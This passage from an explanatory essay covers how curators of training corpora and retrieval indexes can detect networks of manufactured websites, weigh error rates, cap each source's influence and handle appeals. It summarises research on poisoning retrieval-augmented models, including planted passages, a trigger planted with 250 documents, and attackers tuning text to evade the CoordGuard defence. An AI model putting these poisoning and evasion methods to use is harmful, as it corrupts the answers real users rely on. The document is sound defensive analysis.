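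An unusually large number of tracking identifiers can also be a clue, though not a reliable one. The site prykoly.ru carried 94, and a security scanner found code on it associated with a service that sells links. But the website of Portland's public schools carried 88, apparently because it used different identifiers for different pages.

These codes are least useful for content published only for crawlers. Its publisher earns nothing from adverts and may not care about visitor statistics, so the pages may have no codes to compare. Servers and registrations are harder to do without, but a shared server address is weak evidence by itself, since a cheap hosting company may put thousands of unrelated customers on one machine. The Pravda network's sites were easy to link because they shared a domain. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) reported 140 subdomains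 by early 2025.

Investigators can search for copied text and shared infrastructure together. ASD at GMF (2024), a research group at the German Marshall Fund, worked with ISD and the University of Amsterdam on the Information Laundromat, an open-source tool that looks for both. A match in both text and infrastructure is stronger evidence than a match in either alone, though some honest publishers' sites would also match in both.

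### News agencies, newspaper chains and mirrors

News agencies cause the most obvious false alarms. Hundreds of newspapers may print the same Associated Press report within the hour, which looks like a coordinated campaign in a copying network. Horne and colleagues found that the Associated Press, Reuters and the Russian agency TASS were each the source of much of the copied text in their own group of sites. A curator can keep a list of agencies and ignore copies that credit them. Smaller suppliers are easier to miss. For example, the Daily Caller News Foundation lets any eligible publisher with a large audience reprint its articles for free.

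Local newspaper chains are harder to clear of suspicion because they match in all three networks. Their papers share an owner, a server and tracking codes, link to each other in every footer, and print the same national news. The study of 194 sources left out small local outlets, so it doesn't measure how often a copying test would flag them. A reasonable check is to remove everything that also appears elsewhere and see whether any local news remains. Chains also usually name their owner, which a covert network has reason to hide.

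Mirrors are copies of a whole site at another address, set up as backups or to make downloads faster. Of the 1,000 sites in the AltaVista sample, 35 were other addresses for a site better known under a different name. A mirror should match its original almost completely and be labelled as a mirror, but spammers can use mirrors to attract links. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe sites that offered copies of useful technical documentation for this purpose and contained hidden links to spam pages. A curator could detect this by comparing a mirror's outgoing links with those of the original, but not by comparing the articles alone.

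### Networks that leave no connections

An operator can avoid linking its sites to each other at no cost, so a link map may show no connection among a hundred sites run by the same operator. Hosting and registering each site separately takes money and effort, and a single mistake can reveal the connection. Investigators found many of the known networks through such mistakes, so careful operators will be harder to find than those networks suggest.

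Rewriting each article for each site used to be expensive, but a language model can now do it for very little. A test that requires a similarity of 0.85 in wording would miss the rewritten versions. It would also miss translations, because an English article has few words in common with its Russian source. Software that compares meaning can match both, but it would also match honest newspapers, since they report the same events every day. A curator would then have to rely on timing and choice of subject, for example whether forty sites keep picking the same obscure stories in the same order, though busy newsrooms that follow the same news agencies will do some of that too.

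## Combining the signals and deciding what to do with a flagged source

No single signal can settle whether a site is manufactured, mainly because manufactured sites are probably rare. As in the search for paper mills, the reliability of a flag depends on the base rate. Suppose a curator tests a million sites, of which 0.5% are manufactured, and the test catches 80% of the manufactured sites and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. These percentages are hypothetical, since nobody has measured them for the web.

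| | Sites | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Honest | 995,000 | 29,850 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 33,850 |

Only 11.8% of the flagged sites are manufactured, so the test flags about seven and a half honest sites for each manufactured one.

Even if the test caught all 5,000 manufactured sites, the share of flagged sites that are manufactured would rise only to 14.3%. Wrongly flagging fewer honest sites would help much more. If the test still caught 80% of manufactured sites but wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest ones instead of 3%, the share would rise to 57%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about software that looks for computer break-ins. Suppose a network logs a million events a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a system that caught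 every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one innocent event in 100,000. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms that were mostly false.

*Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (Hounsel, Holland and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for a classifier based on domain registrations, security certificates and hosting. The classifier did very well on a test set with about 550 sites each of disinformation, real news and other content. The researchers then ran it for five days on 1,326,151 live websites, checked 100 of the sites it had labelled as disinformation, and found that only about five were.

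Rarity was probably not the only reason. About a third of the disinformation sites in the training data were still online, while all the news sites were, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise dead sites. Hounsel and colleagues still thought it accurate enough to be useful, because a person could quickly discard the false alarms. The classifier also led them to two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported.

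### What a second signal adds

Now suppose the curator has a second test with the same error rates and acts only on sites that both tests flag. The result depends on whether the two tests wrongly flag the same honest sites.

| Rule | Manufactured sites flagged | Honest sites flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4,000 | 29,850 | 11.8% |
| Both tests, independent errors | 3,200 | 896 | 78.1% |
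| Both tests, overlapping errors | 3,600 | 17,910 | 16.7% |

In the last row, the second test flags 90% of the manufactured sites that the first test caught, but also 60% of the honest sites that the first test wrongly flagged. A second flag so correlated with the first raises the odds that a site is manufactured by a factor of only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the tests' errors are independent, the second flag raises the odds by a factor of 0.8/0.03, or about 27.

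Many of the signals for websites probably overlap, because one innocent fact can trigger several of them. The retired botanist's site has a young domain and few inbound links because it is new. A newspaper chain's sites share text and servers because they have the same owner. A curator should therefore combine signals that have different innocent explanations. To measure how much two tests overlap, the curator can hand-check a few hundred sites that one test flagged and count how many of the honest ones the other test also flags.

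In Mohasel Arjomandi's citation audit, the test for excessive citations was 10.5 times as likely to flag a journal that Clarivate had listed for stacking as it was to flag journals in general. Running the test with seven ways of sorting journals into fields, and requiring all seven to agree, raised this only to 13.9 times. A simpler rule, based on the largest donor's share, overlapped much less with the original test. Both flagged only about 22% of the journals that either one flagged. These figures imply that requiring both would flag listed journals roughly 19 times as often as others, but would find only six of the 28 listed journals.

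### Choosing an action

How sure a curator needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If *p* is the probability that a flagged site is manufactured, acting on the flag is worthwhile when

*p* × benefit if the site is manufactured > (1 − *p*) × harm if it is honest

With the single test above, an action is justified only if its harm to an honest site is less than about 13% of the benefit. Removal would rarely meet that condition, but several milder actions might.

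| Action | Cost to an honest site if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|
| Cap the share that any source or cluster may contribute | None, unless it publishes a great deal |
| Count copied claims once | Small, unless the curator credits the claim to the wrong site |
| Hold for human review | Delay |
| Give less weight | Less influence on every answer |
| Warn users at retrieval | Some readers distrust it |
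| Decline to answer at retrieval | Users don't get its information |
| Remove | Complete loss of influence |

**Review** is feasible only for short lists. At ten minutes a site, checking all 33,850 flagged sites would take three people a year, or about 5,600 hours. Checking the 4,096 that two independent tests flag would take one person about four months. The reviewers would also need to read the sites' languages.

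**Counting copied claims once** is easy if the copies are identical and hard if someone has reworded them. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested filters on groups of planted passages. A filter based on shared words caught every group of near-identical copies but no reworded group. A filter based on meaning caught 98.6% of the reworded groups at one setting, but it also wrongly matched 12.1% of honest pairs of passages on the same topic. A stricter setting caught 85.8% and wrongly matched 1.8%. Ten search results make 45 pairs, so even the stricter setting would produce an average of about 0.8 false matches per ten honest results on the same topic.

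*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that some queries did worse when unreliable sources were given less weight. It also leaves open what would happen if publishers faked the information used to score reliability.

A warning can depend on the user's question. Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose that a system should pass a page, exclude it, send it for review, or keep it and tell the user about the publisher's interest in the subject. The system could then use the weedkiller manufacturer's file of doses in an answer that names the manufacturer as the source. It would need to give a stronger warning, or exclude the file, if the user asked which brand was best.

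Excluding flagged pages can discard a lot of evidence. Zhou and colleagues had reviewers score 200 real pages for undisclosed interests and similar problems. They sent 14 pages for further review because the reviewers couldn't assess them. Excluding pages that scored at least 0.6 out of 1 kept 79.5% of the evidence, with higher-ranked pages counted more heavily. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 kept only 45.9%. The study did not test whether excluding pages improved answers.

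Warnings also lose their value if most of them are wrong, as Axelsson feared would happen with alarms. Alyukov and colleagues add that alarm about disinformation can make people more sceptical of credible sources. Declining to answer does even more harm. The cautious system described in *Cordon-MAS* (2026) answered only 40% to 79% of questions, depending on the dataset, when nobody was attacking it.

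### Acting before training and after retrieval

A curator has to act on doubts about a source before training starts, but holding a source back at that stage usually does little harm. In the example, holding back every flagged site would remove 3.4% of sites from one edition of the corpus, and the curator could restore the wrongly flagged ones in the next. The loss would be serious mainly for subjects and languages with few other sources.

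The operator of a search index can admit more doubtful pages than a curator of training data can, because it can drop them later. It also has more reason to admit pages quickly, since a page about yesterday's flood may be useless next month. But a later correction doesn't help someone who has already used ten times the correct dose of weedkiller. Where a wrong answer could cause harm like this, the operator should be as cautious as the curator.

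### Retrieval defences that limit each source

A retrieval system can also limit the influence of each source without deciding which are manufactured. Many such defences check for agreement among the retrieved documents.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer the question from each document separately. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. The model then writes its final answer from that set.

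*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every group of three from eight retrieved passages, 56 in all. It represents each group as a point, with similar meanings close together, and finds the smallest ball that contains more than half the points. The model answers from a weighted average of the passages in the group at the centre. One planted passage has limited influence because 35 of the 56 groups don't contain it.

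The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Attack success is the share of answers that the planted text changed as intended. The three tests used different models and attacks, so each defence is comparable only with the undefended system in the same test.

| Test and defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One of ten documents planted, in top position** | | | |
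| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | not given here |
| Shen and colleagues | 66.0% | 59.6% | not given here |
| **20% of eight passages planted** | | | |
| No defence | 61% | 26% | 46% |
| Tan and colleagues | 60% | 62% | 1% |
| **Up to three of five passages planted** | | | |
| No defence | 32.8% | 15.8% | 57.6% |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 21.6% | 14.9% | 51.2% |
| CoordGuard, always on | 19.2% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
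| CoordGuard, only on unusual results | 31.5% | 21.2% | 33.1% |

The first two defences work very well while planted texts are a small minority. Shen and colleagues prove that theirs is robust if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction checker makes few mistakes. With a perfect checker, the limit rises to just under half. Tan and colleagues' guarantee already fails with two planted passages among eight, because only 20 of the 56 groups are then clean, which is less than a majority. The defence in *TriShieldRAG* (2026) also requires poisoned documents to be a minority.

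The last test in the table breaks this condition. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) planted three passages for each question and gave the model the top five results. All three planted passages were among the five in 52.9% of cases, so a few documents in a huge index can make up most of what the model reads. The setup favoured the attacker because the planted passages skipped the first stage of the search. When they had to pass that stage too, they formed a majority in 19.9% of cases.

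CoordGuard, the researchers' own defence, treats close agreement as a possible warning sign. It looks for a group of passages that are unusually similar both to each other and to the question. It can remove a group for every question or only when the group's score is unusually high. Removing a group every time greatly reduces attack success, but it also removes honest passages that agree and doesn't reliably restore the right answer. Of the answers the attack had changed, 21% became correct and 61% became some other answer.

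CoordGuard is weakest against a single planted passage, because it belongs to no group. Methods based on agreement have the most trouble with several planted passages, and neither approach works if every retrieved source belongs to the same network. As *Cordon-MAS* points out, nothing in the documents then distinguishes collusion from real agreement, so the system needs outside evidence such as provenance.

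### The case for limiting influence per source

The same approach could apply to training. A curator could cap the number of pages from each source and leave the pages themselves unjudged. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Curators can't check whether most texts are true.
2. A publisher needs a lot of text to change a model's answers.
3. Curators can tell which texts come from the same source.
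4. Agreement among independent sources is better evidence than repetition by one source.
5. A limit costs honest publishers less than it costs producers of manufactured content.

If all five hold, curators should limit each source's influence instead of judging each text.

Checking whether claims are true is impractical for billions of web pages, at least with the methods in published pipelines. It is much more practical at retrieval, where a system has only a few documents and a strong model could, for example, compare a weedkiller dose with the official label. Checking at corpus scale will also become more practical as it takes less compute.

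**Volume** matters mainly for subjects that many other pages cover, such as which of two car makers is better. In the experiments described earlier, 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger and a single page could fill a data void, so a cap of 1,000 pages per source would prevent neither.

**Counting independent sources** is the hardest part, because networks of sites are often built to look independent. Suppose a network has 100 sites with 100 pages each, and the curator accepts at most 100 pages per source. All 10,000 pages get in if the curator treats every site as a separate source, but only 100 get in if the curator discovers that the sites belong together. If the curator links only 80 of the sites, 2,100 pages get in, with 100 coming from the linked sites and 2,000 from the other 20. This still removes 79% of the pages, so a cap is useful even though no curator will find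 every connection.

Independent agreement is good evidence for a claim, but its absence doesn't make the claim false. A local newspaper may be the first to report a chemical leak, and one gardener may notice that every other site has copied the wrong dose. Li and colleagues found this problem in their own defence, CoordGuard. In 80% of the honest questions on which it reduced accuracy, the group of passages it removed was the only support for the right answer.

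A majority vote may discard a minority report such as the gardener's correction because most sites disagree with it. A cap keeps the correction at full weight and only stops the copied mistake from gaining weight with each repetition, provided the curator recognises the copies. If a curator reduces the weight of every claim that only one source makes, true claims will lose weight along with false ones.

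**The harm to honest publishers** depends on where the curator sets the cap. Most small sites would never reach it, but encyclopedias, courts and national newspapers would. The curator would have to exempt some of them by hand, and the exemptions would favour institutions the curator already knows.

The argument therefore supports limiting repetition from one source, at least where many other sources cover the subject, but not as a substitute for judging texts. A curator still has to check important facts, especially when only one or two sources address a question.

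### Who bears the errors

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 20,000 of the 995,000 honest sites in the example are in small languages, and the test wrongly flags a quarter of them but only 2.5% of the other honest sites. The overall false-alarm rate would be 3%, but small-language sites would make up 17% of the false alarms despite being only 2% of honest sites.

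Removing them would also do more damage, because there is less text to replace them. If a filter kept every Uyghur page from state outlets' own sites but wrongly removed a quarter of the other Uyghur pages, the outlets' share of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2 would rise from 17.8% to 22.4%. A curator should measure false alarms separately for each language and, where they are high, set a different threshold or use a milder action.

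New publishers face similar problems, though some of these ease as their sites age. The infrastructure classifier used domain age as a signal. In that study, disinformation sites also used cheap registrars and mass-market hosts more often, but so do honest people starting a site on a small budget.

Dissidents may be at greater risk of being wrongly flagged because censorship can trigger several signals at once. An exiled newspaper might hide its owner's name, move to a new domain after a government blocks the old one, and publish copies at several addresses. Its readers might use tools that conceal their visits. The signals would then seem to confirm one another even though they all had the same cause, so requiring more of them, which protects most honest publishers, would not protect the newspaper. The state broadcaster it criticises would have an old domain, a named owner and plenty of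 measurable traffic.

### Published rules and secret ones

Publishers change their behaviour once they know how a test works. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run publicly released filters on planted text before posting it. Keeping the filters secret makes that harder, but a publisher can't contest a rule it doesn't know.

Some rules remain useful after curators publish them. A producer who knows the cap is 100 pages per source still has to create and conceal more sources to get more pages in. But a spelling error or reused template stops being a useful clue once the producer learns that curators look for it. Curators can therefore publish caps and general criteria while keeping specific clues private.

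Exact thresholds are harder to classify, but a curator who relies on a strict one has good reason to keep its value private. Li and colleagues tested CoordGuard against an attacker who chose passages to lower its score. When the defence removed a group every time, attack success rose only from 18.0% to 21.9%. A version that acted only on very high scores intervened in 13% of attacks instead of 33%, and attack success reached 50.5%, not far below the 59% with no defence.

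Clarivate doesn't publish its exact formulas or thresholds for suppressing journals, but for many of the journals it suppresses, it publishes the percentages behind the decision, which outsiders can partly check. Web curators could similarly tell a site's owner which kind of signal caused a flag and what they measured. They could also let independent auditors see the full rules and test them on honest sites from different groups. Auditors can find a biased rule, but they can't speak for an individual publisher, so curators who keep their rules secret still need to offer some way to appeal.

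### What an appeal would look like

At present, an owner may never learn that a corpus has left their site out. An appeal could begin with a public page where anyone can enter a web address and see whether the curator has removed it, limited it or held it for review. It would then need four things:

- **A reason**, such as "unusually high output for its readership", with the figures behind it.
- **A chance to correct the evidence**, for instance by showing that a court's cases explain its number of pages.
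- **A reviewer** who reads the language and did not make the original decision.
- **A deadline**, perhaps a few days for a search index and the next edition for a training corpus.

A curator shouldn't require owners to reveal their names, because that could endanger the exiled newspaper. A press freedom group or university that knows the editors could vouch for them instead. Operators of manufactured sites would appeal too, and might use the replies to learn which signals to avoid. The curator could limit this by hearing one appeal for each cluster of connected sites. Anyone who argued the sites were separate would have to provide evidence.

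An appeal can restore a site only to later training corpora. This is another reason to remove sites sparingly and to review those from the most vulnerable groups before training begins.
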